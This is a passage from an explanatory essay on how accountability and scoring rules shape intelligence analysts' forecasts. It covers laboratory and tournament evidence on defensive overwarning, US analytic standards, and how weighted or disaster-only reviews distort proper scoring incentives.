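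A later experiment supports only part of this. In *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, Ruscio asked 112 people to make the kind of prediction that clinicians make about patients. Accountability made their confidence more realistic under some conditions, but was unrelated to their accuracy. The safer conclusion is that accountability can help people judge how much they know without necessarily increasing their knowledge. That helps overconfident people, but is less obviously useful for the Canadian analysts described earlier, who had too little confidence in their forecasts.

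### When accountability gives weight to trivia

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, suspected that the habit of considering everything would do harm where much of the information was worthless. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, or the likelihood that a psychotherapy patient called David was a child abuser. Some participants got only useful facts, such as how many hours a week Robert studied (31 or 3). Others also got details, such as how often Robert played tennis, that at least 80% of a separate group of students had judged useless for the prediction. The accountable participants knew from the start that they would have a taped interview about how they used the information, and they had no hint of what the interviewer wanted to hear, which put them close to the conditions that favour self-criticism.

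When participants had only the useful fact, accountability made almost no difference. The anonymous group's predictions for Robert were 0.58 grade points from the university average of 3.0, and the accountable group's were 0.62 away. When useless details were added, those distances fell to 0.32 and 0.11. The details therefore cancelled a little under half of the effect of Robert's study habits in the anonymous group and more than four-fifths of it in the accountable group. The results for David were very similar.

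The participants' notes show how this happened. One participant read that Robert had never dated anybody for more than two months, took it as a sign of emotional instability, and concluded that his grades would suffer. Another decided that he must be superficial because he was cheerful. The accountable participants also wrote more complex impressions, which in other experiments had been associated with better judgment.

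When Tetlock and Boettger added facts that really did point the same way, such as that Robert enjoyed intellectual work, the accountable participants moved further from the average than the anonymous group did. They were therefore not simply playing safe, which would have kept them near the average whatever they read. Accountability made people use more of the evidence, but it did not make them better at telling which evidence was worth using.

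Analysts may also hedge their forecasts because they conscientiously give weight to every detail in an intelligence file, including the many details of doubtful value. This would lead them to understate strong evidence of either an attack or safety, even without fear. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Canadian analysts.

The experiment doesn't show whether having to justify a judgment would make analysts warn too much or too little about rare threats. The average student was also in the middle of the scale, so participants would have given the same answers whether they retreated to the average or to the middle. For a terrorist attack, the base rate might be 1%, while the middle of the scale is 50%. An analyst who falls back on the base rate will warn too little, and one who falls back on the middle will warn far too much.

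### Decisions that create victims

The clearest sign of fear of blame comes from *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994). Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market, given its expected benefits and the risk of side effects. They were especially unwilling to accept risk if the drug was not yet on sale and if they felt accountable for the decision. When such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed.

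Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to two motives that reinforce each other. People generally dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and decision makers want to avoid blame. If a new drug kills a patient, the death can be traced to somebody's decision to approve it, but a death for lack of the drug is much harder to trace to a decision.

An analyst's errors can look similarly lopsided. If an attack follows an all-clear, both the victims and the analyst who gave the all-clear can be identified. A false alarm may delay a few thousand passengers and waste some patrols, but few people will ever connect that with an analyst. On this reading, we would expect accountable analysts to prefer false alarms to misses more strongly than the actual harms justify. This is the closest parallel to defensive overwarning in the laboratory research.

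The parallel with the drug study is not exact. Its participants avoided changing the status quo, but a warning is often a call to change it. If the likely response to a warning is an air strike, the identifiable victims will be the people bombed, and the same two motives would favour silence. The participants also made the decision themselves, whereas analysts advise someone else who decides.

Intelligence analysts can also delay or pass the buck, by waiting for one more report or saying only that something "could" happen. Fear of blame might therefore produce late and vague warnings as readily as frequent ones. The drug study shows that accountability made participants more cautious about one kind of error than about the other. It does not establish that the cautious participants were making a mistake because, as Tetlock and Boettger add, a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or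 political framework can be reasonable in another.

### From students to professionals

Researchers have run many more experiments since 1999. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They report that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but caution that the findings do not always apply to public administration.

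The most common finding in that review is that accountable people spend longer on a decision. Hall (2015) still describes accountability as both reducing and amplifying cognitive biases, and adds other harms, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

About 83% of these studies took place in a laboratory and 73% used students. The effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals, possibly because students are more compliant. So the effect sizes in the experiments above are probably a poor guide to the effects on working analysts, and if anything too large, at least where the stakes are equally low.

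*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) reports a rare attempt to repeat a classic student experiment with professionals. In the original, Tetlock asked students in 1983 to judge a murder suspect. The new version, run in the Netherlands, concerned a chief executive whose semi-public organisation had gone bankrupt. Its three samples were 86 students, 77 professional regulators, and 85 judges and other legal professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence, half of them incriminating, and estimated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100.

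In the first two samples, the experiment could not test accountability because some participants missed or ignored the notice that somebody would assess their judgments. A rule that analysts barely notice will presumably have little effect too. For the judges and lawyers, the researchers made accountability harder to overlook by having participants expect to answer face to face to their peers and professors, and this worked. Accountable participants took longer, remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes about it. But they were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other in connected reasoning instead of listing them. This was the study's closest measure of the complex thought seen in the earlier experiments, but it was crude because it depended largely on whether people had written in bullet points.

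Having to justify a judgment seems to make professionals more careful too, but the evidence that it deepens their reasoning is weaker. Experience helped separately, as the regulators made half as many factual mistakes as the students. However, the order in which they read the evidence swayed the regulators at least as much as it did the students.

Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, also found conformity among professionals, in a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information, and it raised their confidence whether or not they were right. Tetlock and Kim found the opposite effect on confidence. However, advertising staff usually know what their clients and bosses like, whereas Tetlock and Kim's participants had no particular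 view to cater to, so the theory would predict a difference.

Field evidence remains scarce. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) reports that no previous field experiment had tested in a workplace whether accountability reduces discrimination, though employers often hear that it will. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that most earlier experiments lasted a single session and used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so participants could not learn from their errors. Analysts spend years on the same region and may adapt to accountability in ways that a single session cannot show.

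### An analyst who expects an inquiry

Suppose a terrorism analyst knows that an attack without a warning will bring an inquiry, while a needless warning will bring a few complaints at most. One of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions holds, because the analyst knows about the inquiry before forming a view. Most of the others fail. The inquiry will meet only if there has been an attack, so the analyst can already predict that its members will want to know why nobody warned of it. They will examine one disastrous result rather than the analyst's record. They will be well informed, but they will also know that the attack happened, which puts the analyst at a disadvantage.

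According to the theory, an analyst who knows the audience's preference and has not yet taken a position will shift towards that preference, which here means towards a warning.

This is an inference, and none of the experiments tested it. No participant had to warn of an attack or face an inquiry for missing one. Tetlock and colleagues measured shifts in political opinions, where people can move half a point towards a stranger's view without penalty and without contradicting any evidence. A Virginia Tech thesis, *The social context of accountability*, comes a little closer, because its 191 participants rated somebody's performance. Accountable raters who knew that their supervisor took a negative view gave more unfavourable ratings. But a performance rating is still partly a matter of taste, while an analyst who writes 40% instead of 5% is misreporting an estimate that can be checked against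 events.

The theory also predicts that fear of an inquiry can cause underwarning. An analyst who has already issued an all-clear has a position to defend and may explain away troubling reports as they come in, just as participants who had already rated the policies looked for reasons to support their ratings. The same fear could then cause overwarning about new threats and underwarning about threats that an agency has already dismissed. A study that averaged the two might find no overall effect.

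In everyday review, by contrast, the theory predicts self-criticism if managers read every draft and analysts cannot guess what they will say. The experiment with Robert suggests that self-criticism combined with a lot of information can lead to hedging. The theory would fit both the cautious Canadian forecasts and the complaint that terrorism analysts cry wolf, since the two groups may have had different audiences in mind, but no direct evidence supports this explanation.

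Real analysts also answer to several audiences at once. Tetlock and Mellers worry that analysts who know the views of managers and politicians all too well may write reports that flatter them. Pressure from a minister who wants to hear that a war is going well would conflict with pressure from the imagined inquiry, and the experiments give little idea which would affect the analyst more. Tetlock cautioned Beck that it is hard to extrapolate from the laboratory to politics, which is much messier.

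If the inference is right, though, it suggests that an agency should have reviewers examine a random sample of forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Analysts would still know that inquiries follow disasters, but these reviewers would have no missed disaster to explain, and an analyst preparing for them could not tell whether they would prefer a warning or an all-clear.

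## Should analysts answer for their method or for their results?

Reviewers who read a forecast before anyone knows the outcome can judge only how the analyst reached it. Supporters of process accountability would apply the same standard afterwards, because sound methods sometimes give bad results. Suppose an analyst correctly puts each of 50 unrelated threats at 2% for the coming year and gives an all-clear on every one. There is a 64% chance that at least one materialises. If one does, an overseer who looks only at results will blame the analyst for a miss, even though all 50 estimates were right. An analyst who expects this has a reason to write 20% instead of 2%. Judging analysts only on their method removes that reason, as long as overseers still do so after an attack.

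Supporters of outcome accountability reply that overseers who never check results cannot know whether the approved method works. Tetlock and Mellers add that good analysts may find better methods than any rulebook describes, and that analysts judged on method may put their effort into looking rigorous.

### The early experiments

The early laboratory results mostly favour process accountability, according to a review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Simonson and Staw (1992) looked for ways to stop people from committing more resources to a failing course of action because of what they had already spent. Some participants expected an interviewer to ask how they had made their decisions (process accountability), while others expected to explain why their decisions had succeeded or failed (outcome accountability). Process accountability made people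 less inclined to keep backing a failure. An analyst who has told ministers to expect an invasion may feel a similar pull to keep predicting it.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants for probability judgments about other people's attitudes. One group expected an interview about their reasoning. Another group learned that the experimenters would compare their answers with the predictions of a statistical model, and could earn a bonus for doing well. The group expecting an interview gave better calibrated probabilities. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened holding people accountable for outcomes to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but gives no guidance.

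Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants under process accountability did not know which methods the interviewer considered good, and this is the situation in which Lerner and Tetlock expect self-criticism. But organisations usually tell staff which methods they approve of, and staff can satisfy them by following those methods, whether or not they are good.

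The experimenters may also have shown the two groups different degrees of respect. An interview about someone's reasoning suggests that the interviewer values their opinion, while a cash bonus for right answers does not. Patil and colleagues say that small changes of wording, such as "help us to understand" instead of "justify", can turn a hostile demand into a friendly question, citing a meta-analysis of accountability experiments that Vieider and Tetlock were then working on. Part of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from treating people more respectfully.

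Some experiments found the opposite. De Langhe and colleagues (2011) found that outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required understanding how several cues fit together. Judging whether a government will attack its neighbour is probably more like the second kind. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) found that people accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow a rule the experimenters had given them, which is an advantage only if people can improve on the rule.

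### The American analytic standards

American intelligence agencies tell analysts which methods they approve of. Congress required common standards in 2004, after inquiries into the 11 September attacks and the Iraq war. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments require annual training and give more independence to the ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure.

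The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Reports must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate intelligence from assumptions, consider alternatives, show relevance to the reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgments, make accurate judgments, and use visuals where they help.

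Some of these rules would discourage overwarning if agencies enforced them. An analyst who changes a judgment must explain what new information or reasoning led to the change, which would make it awkward to raise every estimate after a scandal. The accuracy standard tells analysts not to avoid hard judgments for fear of error, and to be clear about the likelihood and timing of what they predict. Analysts must also express likelihood with terms from fixed lists, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "almost certain" means 95–99%.

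However, the vocabulary is too coarse for rare attacks. Its lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, which is almost exactly the range in which the frightened analyst in the worked example overwarns. The directive also sets no warning threshold, so it would not stop that analyst from issuing a warning at 3%.

The standard on alternatives could even encourage overwarning. It puts particular weight on unlikely events with serious consequences, so an analyst can add an alarming scenario to almost any report and expect credit for thoroughness. The analyst should also say how likely the scenario is, but a reader may remember the scenario and forget its likelihood.

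### How evaluators rate compliance

Riehle (2025), who spent his career in American intelligence, describes the rating system in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* Each year an ODNI group draws a random sample of reports. Two graders separately mark each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard, then agree on a grade, which a third person reviews. ODNI sends Congress a summary of the findings. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs a similar review every six months, using pairs of analysts from outside the division that wrote the report.

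Because the sample is random, graders see uneventful reports as well as any that came before a disaster. But the ODNI graders normally skip the accuracy standard because accuracy is so hard to establish. The Defense Intelligence Agency publishes its scores internally only in aggregate and does not give analysts their own. It uses the scores to decide what to emphasise in training.

This holds the organisation accountable for its methods far more than it does the analyst. An analyst who fears personal blame for a missed attack gets no personal credit for a careful all-clear and has no rating to show an inquiry. The main argument for process accountability is that it protects careful people from bad luck, but it can do so only if somebody has recorded that they were careful.

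### Rituals and like-minded raters

Ratings can also become a formality. When Riehle took charge of counterintelligence analysis for the Department of Defense in 2011, he found an evaluation process that "was not serious" and produced little usable data. He rebuilt it and trained the graders, but the new process did not last long after he left. He cites a warning from the researcher Tim van Gelder that a tired or bored rater may check for superficial signs of compliance. The Defense Intelligence Agency's head of analysis reported in 2010 that its scores were steadily improving, but they would also have risen if analysts had only become better at appearing to comply.

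Tetlock and Mellers point out another problem, which is that supervisors' beliefs about what will happen can affect how they judge an analyst's method, and that colleagues may call a dissenter "process deficient". In an agency that has just missed an attack, reviewers will probably demand more evidence for an all-clear than for a warning. An analyst could then get a better mark for method by warning, which would bring back the bias that process accountability was supposed to remove.

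An agency could test whether raters favor alarming conclusions by giving them two versions of a report with the same evidence and reasoning but different conclusions. If the more alarming version scored higher, the ratings would be adding to the pressure to overwarn.

### Does rated rigour predict accuracy?

*The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) examines whether the American standards go with better forecasts, using 105 reports that trainee military analysts in the Netherlands wrote on a four-week course between 2018 and 2023. Each report made a checkable prediction about a real security issue. Two raters scored the reports on seven of the nine standards, for a maximum of 21 points, leaving out the standards on visual material and on changes from earlier judgments. For the accuracy standard, they scored how well a report described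 the key factors behind the event, to avoid counting correct predictions twice.

Marcoci and colleagues had earlier found that individual raters using the American scale agreed poorly, and that groups of three did much better. Manger and van der Weide had their two raters practise together and refine the instructions, and the raters then agreed closely on ten new reports.

More rigorous reports contained more accurate forecasts, but the link was modest. The rank correlation between the rigour score and the Brier score, where lower is better, was −0.36, so rigour accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in the forecasts' accuracy rankings. Four of the seven standards showed no relation to the Brier score: describing sources, separating facts from assumptions, considering alternatives, and showing relevance. An agency that wanted accuracy might do better to focus on how analysts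 explain uncertainty, make arguments, and identify the factors that matter.

Rigour was more closely related to whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50%. Reports with correct forecasts scored clearly higher for rigour than those with wrong ones, although about a quarter of the reports with correct forecasts had poor rigour. Another 25 forecasts gave roughly even odds. These came from less rigorous reports than the correct forecasts did, and the events they covered happened only 28% of the time, so "even chance" was often a poor description of the evidence.

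None of this shows that making analysts follow the standards would improve their forecasts. Able trainees may be better at both writing and forecasting. The raters were also marking old reports, and may have given higher marks to those they knew had turned out right.

The trainees' calibration curve shows that events happened less often than forecast, at both low and high probabilities. Defensive overwarning would produce this pattern, but the trainees were writing for fictional customers and had no inquiry to fear. If most of the events were threats, something other than fear of blame led the trainees to overpredict them.

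### A ten-month experiment

Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds of accountability on a much larger scale. They used the fourth year of the forecasting tournament that the research agency IARPA sponsored and Tetlock and Mellers's group won. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 events and update their forecasts whenever they liked. The questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015 and whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January. Most forecasters were highly educated Americans. Some worked alone and others in teams of 13.

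All participants took a 90-minute course on good practice, including looking up how often similar events had happened before and reviewing past mistakes. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to outcome, process or hybrid accountability, with the hybrid group scored equally on method and accuracy. The researchers assured the process group that bad luck on a question would not hurt their scores.

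The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from four habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years of the tournament: making more forecasts per question, putting more links in explanations, clicking on more news stories, and writing more "key comments", which were longer explanations. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted. For the other half, trained forecasters from elsewhere in the tournament rated the explanations for usefulness and for insight in applying the course. About 11 people rated each explanation, without seeing who had written it or what probability the writer had given. This partly guards against raters favouring conclusions they share, although an explanation usually makes it obvious which way the writer leaned.

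Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on 135 questions. They used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so scores on yes-or-no questions are double what they would be on the scale used so far.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings after which the reader changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
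| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Nothing | 0.41 | no figure |

The process group did significantly worse than both the outcome and hybrid groups. The differences were much smaller between individual forecasters, with the typical member of the process group scoring only 0.018 worse than one in the outcome group. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group. Individuals in the process and outcome groups started about level, and the outcome group pulled ahead on later questions. Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first and fall behind later.

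The figure for people accountable for nothing deserves much less weight, because Chang and colleagues did not assign them at random. These forecasters joined through press coverage of the tournament, faced fewer entry requirements, used a separate platform, and got neither training nor feedback. Lack of training does not seem to explain their poor score, since untrained forecasters accountable for outcomes scored 0.27, about the same as trained ones, but the other differences might explain it.

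In all three groups, people who reported using more of the good practices forecast more accurately. But the process group, which was rewarded for good practice, was less accurate than people rewarded for accuracy. This may be because a habit such as adding links is a weaker sign of careful work when people do it to raise their score than when they choose to do it themselves.

Differences in feedback could also explain part of the gap. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned how the questions turned out but got a breakdown of their Brier scores only after the season ended. An agency that judged analysts on method and also sent them regular accuracy scores might do better than this process group. The study's appendix includes a sample feedback letter telling a process-accountable forecaster that the organisers will judge "the accuracy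 of your forecasts (outcome)". This is probably a slip, but if the letter went out in that form, some of the process group may also have misunderstood what they had to answer for.

### Persuasion without extra accuracy

The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations. Other forecasters who read one changed their forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group wrote the explanation. So process accountability helped colleagues learn from one another, which matters in an agency where analysts use each other's reasoning in their reports.

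Readers also rated the process group's explanations as more useful. Chang and colleagues traced most of this advantage to the explanations' greater length and heavier use of concepts from the course. This is a concern for using process accountability against overwarning, because a long, well-organised case for an exaggerated threat could score well and also persuade ministers.

### Accuracy is not the mix of errors

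The published comparison covers overall accuracy and does not count misses and false alarms separately. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 15% of the time. A forecaster who says 25% overstates the risk and one who says 5% understates it, but both get the same Brier score on average because both are off by 10 points. The outcome group's better score therefore does not show that its members were less prone to overwarn. The researchers could check this by separating the harmful events from the rest and seeing whether each group's forecasts were too high or too low.

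Nobody in the tournament faced blame that could end a career, either, but American analysts do. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances from which they are learning that "silence is the only job security". Analysts in that position may hold back warnings that their superiors dislike, and a score for either method or accuracy is a weak incentive compared with the risk of dismissal.

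### Salary, bonus and luck

Tetlock and Mellers use a simple model from economics to show why analysts themselves might prefer to answer for method. An analyst's output, *y*, depends on effort, *a*, and luck, *e*:

*y* = *a* + *e*

The agency pays a wage, *w*, made up of a fixed salary, *s*, and a bonus at rate *b* on output:

*w* = *s* + *by*

Under pure process accountability, *b*, the pay for each unit of output, is zero, and an analyst who follows the rules earns the salary whatever happens. A higher *b* gives the analyst more reason to work hard, but it also makes the analyst's pay depend more on luck.

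Suppose an analyst's effort produces 100 units of output, and the analyst earns a salary of 80 plus a bonus of 20% of output. If luck adds or subtracts 50 units of output with equal probability, the analyst earns either 110 or 90. If luck adds or subtracts 200, the analyst earns either 140 or 60. Average pay is 100 in both cases, but most people would rather have a guaranteed 100 than an even gamble between 140 and 60. The more luck affects results, the more a cautious analyst will prefer salary to bonus.

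In the standard textbook version of the model, the best bonus rate for analyst and employer together is

*b* = 1 ÷ (1 + *rkσ*²)

where *r* is the analyst's dislike of risk, *k* is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, and *σ*² is the variance of luck. With no luck involved the rate is 1, and it falls towards zero as luck comes to dominate. Tetlock and Mellers think that the government's own interest is less clear. It wants to reward skill and not luck, but as events become harder to predict, it is also increasingly tempted to push responsibility for mistakes down to the agencies and their analysts.

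An inquiry after a missed attack works like an enormous penalty based on a single, very noisy result. The model gives a good reason not to judge analysts that way, but a much weaker reason not to judge them on hundreds of forecasts, because luck tends to average out. If the forecasts are independent, the luck in an average of 100 varies a tenth as much as the luck in one.

Forecasts of rare threats are hard to judge by results, even with a long record. An analyst who gives each of 100 threats a 1% chance should expect one to materialise. If the true risk is 3%, three should materialise on average, but there is about a one-in-five chance of seeing one or none. A hundred forecasts would therefore often fail to show that the analyst had underestimated the danger threefold. The model also assumes that the agency can measure output, and Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge that nobody has an unbiased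 measure of good analysis.

### Objections to judging results

Tetlock and Mellers list seven objections to scoring analysts on accuracy. Their general answer, on behalf of those who favour scoring, is that there are ways round the problems and that rough measures with known faults are far better than none. They do not go through the list one by one, but each objection has a fairly practical reply:

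| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A sound warning leads to action that prevents the event | Record what action followed and review such warnings separately |
| An unsound forecast leads to action that makes it come true, as when harsh tactics drive a neutral population towards the Taliban | Do the same for these forecasts |
| A shock brings about an unlikely outcome and discredits good analysis | Judge a long record, in which bad luck tends to average out |
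| A shock makes a far-fetched theory look right | Check whether its author can repeat the success |
| Deadlines are arbitrary, so an expert who in 1988 gave the Soviet Union ten years but not five counts as wrong | Ask for probabilities at several deadlines, and compare experts who answered the same question |
| The forecast assumed a policy that the government never adopted | Score only the forecasts whose conditions came about |
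| Overestimating an enemy is the "right mistake" | Let policymakers weigh the two kinds of error, and have analysts report what they believe |

These replies have drawbacks. Comparing experts on the same question requires several of them to answer it, and a small agency may have only one person who knows the country. Scoring only forecasts whose conditions came about leaves out advice on policies the government rejected, perhaps because of that advice. Reviewing influential warnings separately relies on someone's opinion of what would have happened without them, so scoring results still requires judgment.

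Analysts can also manipulate scores. Tetlock and Mellers recall that the food company H. J. Heinz once paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. Managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Managers of analysts could likewise take on more easy questions. For example, issuing hundreds of all-clears about absurd threats would produce an excellent record. They could also persuade whoever keeps score to count an error as "almost right". Analysts competing for individual scores might also withhold information, although an agency can reduce that risk by scoring teams.

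Analysts may take any such scheme as an insult. Tetlock and Mellers observe that people tend to favour outcome accountability for organisations they distrust. For example, critics of big business want statistics on how companies treat minorities, and critics of public schools want test results. If an agency introduces accuracy scores straight after a scandal, its analysts will probably see them as a sign that it has lost trust in them. If Patil and colleagues are right that such signals affect how people respond to accountability, the timing could undermine an otherwise good scheme.

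### Combining the two

Agencies can hold analysts accountable for both their method and their results. Tetlock and Mellers describe a hybrid that banks use, called risk-adjusted return on capital. Traders who make more money are paid more, but only if they stay within risk limits. A trader who makes a fortune by breaking those limits can be fired. An intelligence agency could similarly reward analysts for accuracy only if they describe their sources honestly and state probabilities clearly.

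Chang and colleagues' experiment set no such limits for its hybrid group and simply added the two scores together. The group still got more than half of both the outcome group's advantage in accuracy and the process group's advantage in persuasion. The researchers had worried that conflicting demands might overwhelm people, but found little sign of it.

To reduce defensive overwarning, it may be better to use the two standards on different occasions than to add them together. A long record of forecasts contains enough results to reveal habitual exaggeration, which a review of method could easily miss. A single missed attack reveals very little about an analyst's skill, so an inquiry would do better to ask whether the estimate was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Analysts would then have a reason to avoid inflated estimates in everyday work and less reason to fear a single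 mistaken all-clear. Chang and colleagues tested only an even split between the two scores, so their results cannot show whether this arrangement would work better.

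## Which ways of scoring forecasts remove the reward for overwarning?

A long record of forecasts discourages exaggeration only if analysts get their best score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score meets that condition. But overseers can easily remove this incentive, for example by counting missed attacks more heavily or by giving a prize to the top forecaster.

### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

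Suppose an analyst believes that an attack has probability *q* and reports *r*. The squared error will be (1 − *r*)² if the attack happens and *r*² if it does not. The analyst therefore expects a score of

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the analyst can't change it. The second term is zero when *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score.

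Tetlock and Mellers call probability scoring value-neutral because it penalises overstating and understating a risk equally. They expect it to expose analysts who inflate their probability estimates to draw attention to threats that policymakers might miss. They also hope it will ease partisan suspicions, such as that conservative analysts inflated the danger from Iraq or that liberal ones play down the Iranian nuclear programme.

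However, the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. An analyst who reports a 3% chance as 8% adds only 0.0025 to the expected score, which will deter few people who fear an inquiry.

Other proper scores penalise such errors differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that there are infinitely many proper scores, and the choice can change which forecaster comes out ahead. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 51% does better on average than one of 90% on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score, which is also proper. For rare threats, the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has some appeal. On average, it penalises a five-point exaggeration over four times as much when the true belief is 3% as when it is 50%. It also penalises careless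 all-clears heavily, and a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

### What blame does to the score

If overseers review forecasts only after disasters, they never penalize errors in quiet years. An analyst who believes the probability of a disaster is *q* and reports *r* then faces an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *r*)², which is lowest when *r* is 100%, whatever the analyst believes. Even an analyst who sees a one-in-a-million chance of an attack would do best to report it as certain.

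Overseers may instead review everything but count errors on disasters *w* times as much. The analyst then wants to minimise

*wq*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²

Setting the slope to zero gives the best report:

*r* = *wq* ÷ (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

| Belief | Best report if *w* = 3 | Best report if *w* = 20 | Best report if *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 14% | 51% | 84% |
| 20% | 43% | 83% | 96% |
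| 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% |

The formula multiplies the odds by *w*. A belief of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and a weight of 20 turns these into 20 to 19, or 51%.

Weather forecasters face the same problem with storms. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) explains that scoring forecasts only on extreme events, or giving those events more weight, encourages forecasters to report probabilities that differ from the ones they believe. The size of the difference depends on the weights.

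### Credit that arrives early

The timing of reviews can also introduce weights. An analyst who predicts an attack within the year gets credit as soon as it happens, which could be in March, while one who predicts no attack has to wait until December. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that forecasters who prefer early rewards will overstate the chance of events that can happen early, even under a proper score. Their formula for the best report has the same form as the one above, with the extra weight coming from impatience.

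Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards points soon after each question is settled. They compared 775 questions with scheduled answers, such as election results, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as Ukraine cutting the land bridge between Crimea and Russia. When the 202 active forecasters in the analysis said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on scheduled questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question and balanced the topics.

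The cause may be that people overestimate how quickly things change, rather than impatience. Hoga and Lehmann doubt that a bias in thinking is responsible. On a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, as their theory predicts. That counts against a general tendency to agree with statements, like the one Friedman found among officials. But someone who overestimates change would also give forecasts that are too high when asked whether something will happen and too low when asked whether it won't.

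Hoga and Lehmann prefer a remedy that is easy to implement, in which forecasters answer questions about a fixed date and nobody gets credit before then. This can't stop colleagues from admiring a forecaster as soon as a predicted event happens, even if that is before the fixed date.

### The forecaster's dilemma

In April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Prosecutors accused six scientists and a government official of failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists were eventually acquitted, but the official's conviction stood, with a shorter sentence. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to show how the public judges forecasts mostly after extreme events. For the same reason, people credited economists who had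 predicted the 2008 financial crisis with superior foresight.

A skilled forecaster will often look worse on the disasters than someone who always predicts disaster. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this dilemma with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each was the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know in advance and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. One simulated forecaster knew the predictable part and used it properly. Another didn't know it and always forecast the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast, when the standard deviation of the outcomes was only 1.

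| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. Most of those outcomes were extreme partly because of unforeseeable bad luck, and the extremist's exaggeration happened to make up for it. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes much more predictable, the well-informed forecaster scored best even on the extreme ones, so the dilemma is worst when outcomes are hardest to predict.

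Similar reversals occur in real economic data. Four statistical models forecast American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The one that allowed the economy's behaviour to change over time was the most accurate overall. For growth in the current quarter, its average error was 0.292, compared with 0.330 for a simpler model. But in roughly the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model had a slightly lower error, at 0.654 against 0.659, and did much better on the logarithmic score. Even more strangely, when the comparison was restricted to quarters of high inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter.

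An overseer who has time to review only some forecasts can avoid rewarding overwarning by selecting them according to the probability the analyst gave. Reviewing every forecast above 20%, or every all-clear below 2%, is fair because a well-calibrated analyst should do well on either group. Reviewing every forecast that preceded an attack is unfair because even a well-calibrated analyst may have given some of those attacks a low probability.

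### Weighting thresholds instead of disasters

A government may reasonably care more about forecasts of catastrophe than about other forecasts. It can give them more weight in scoring without rewarding exaggeration, as long as the weight depends on the question and not on whether the catastrophe happens.

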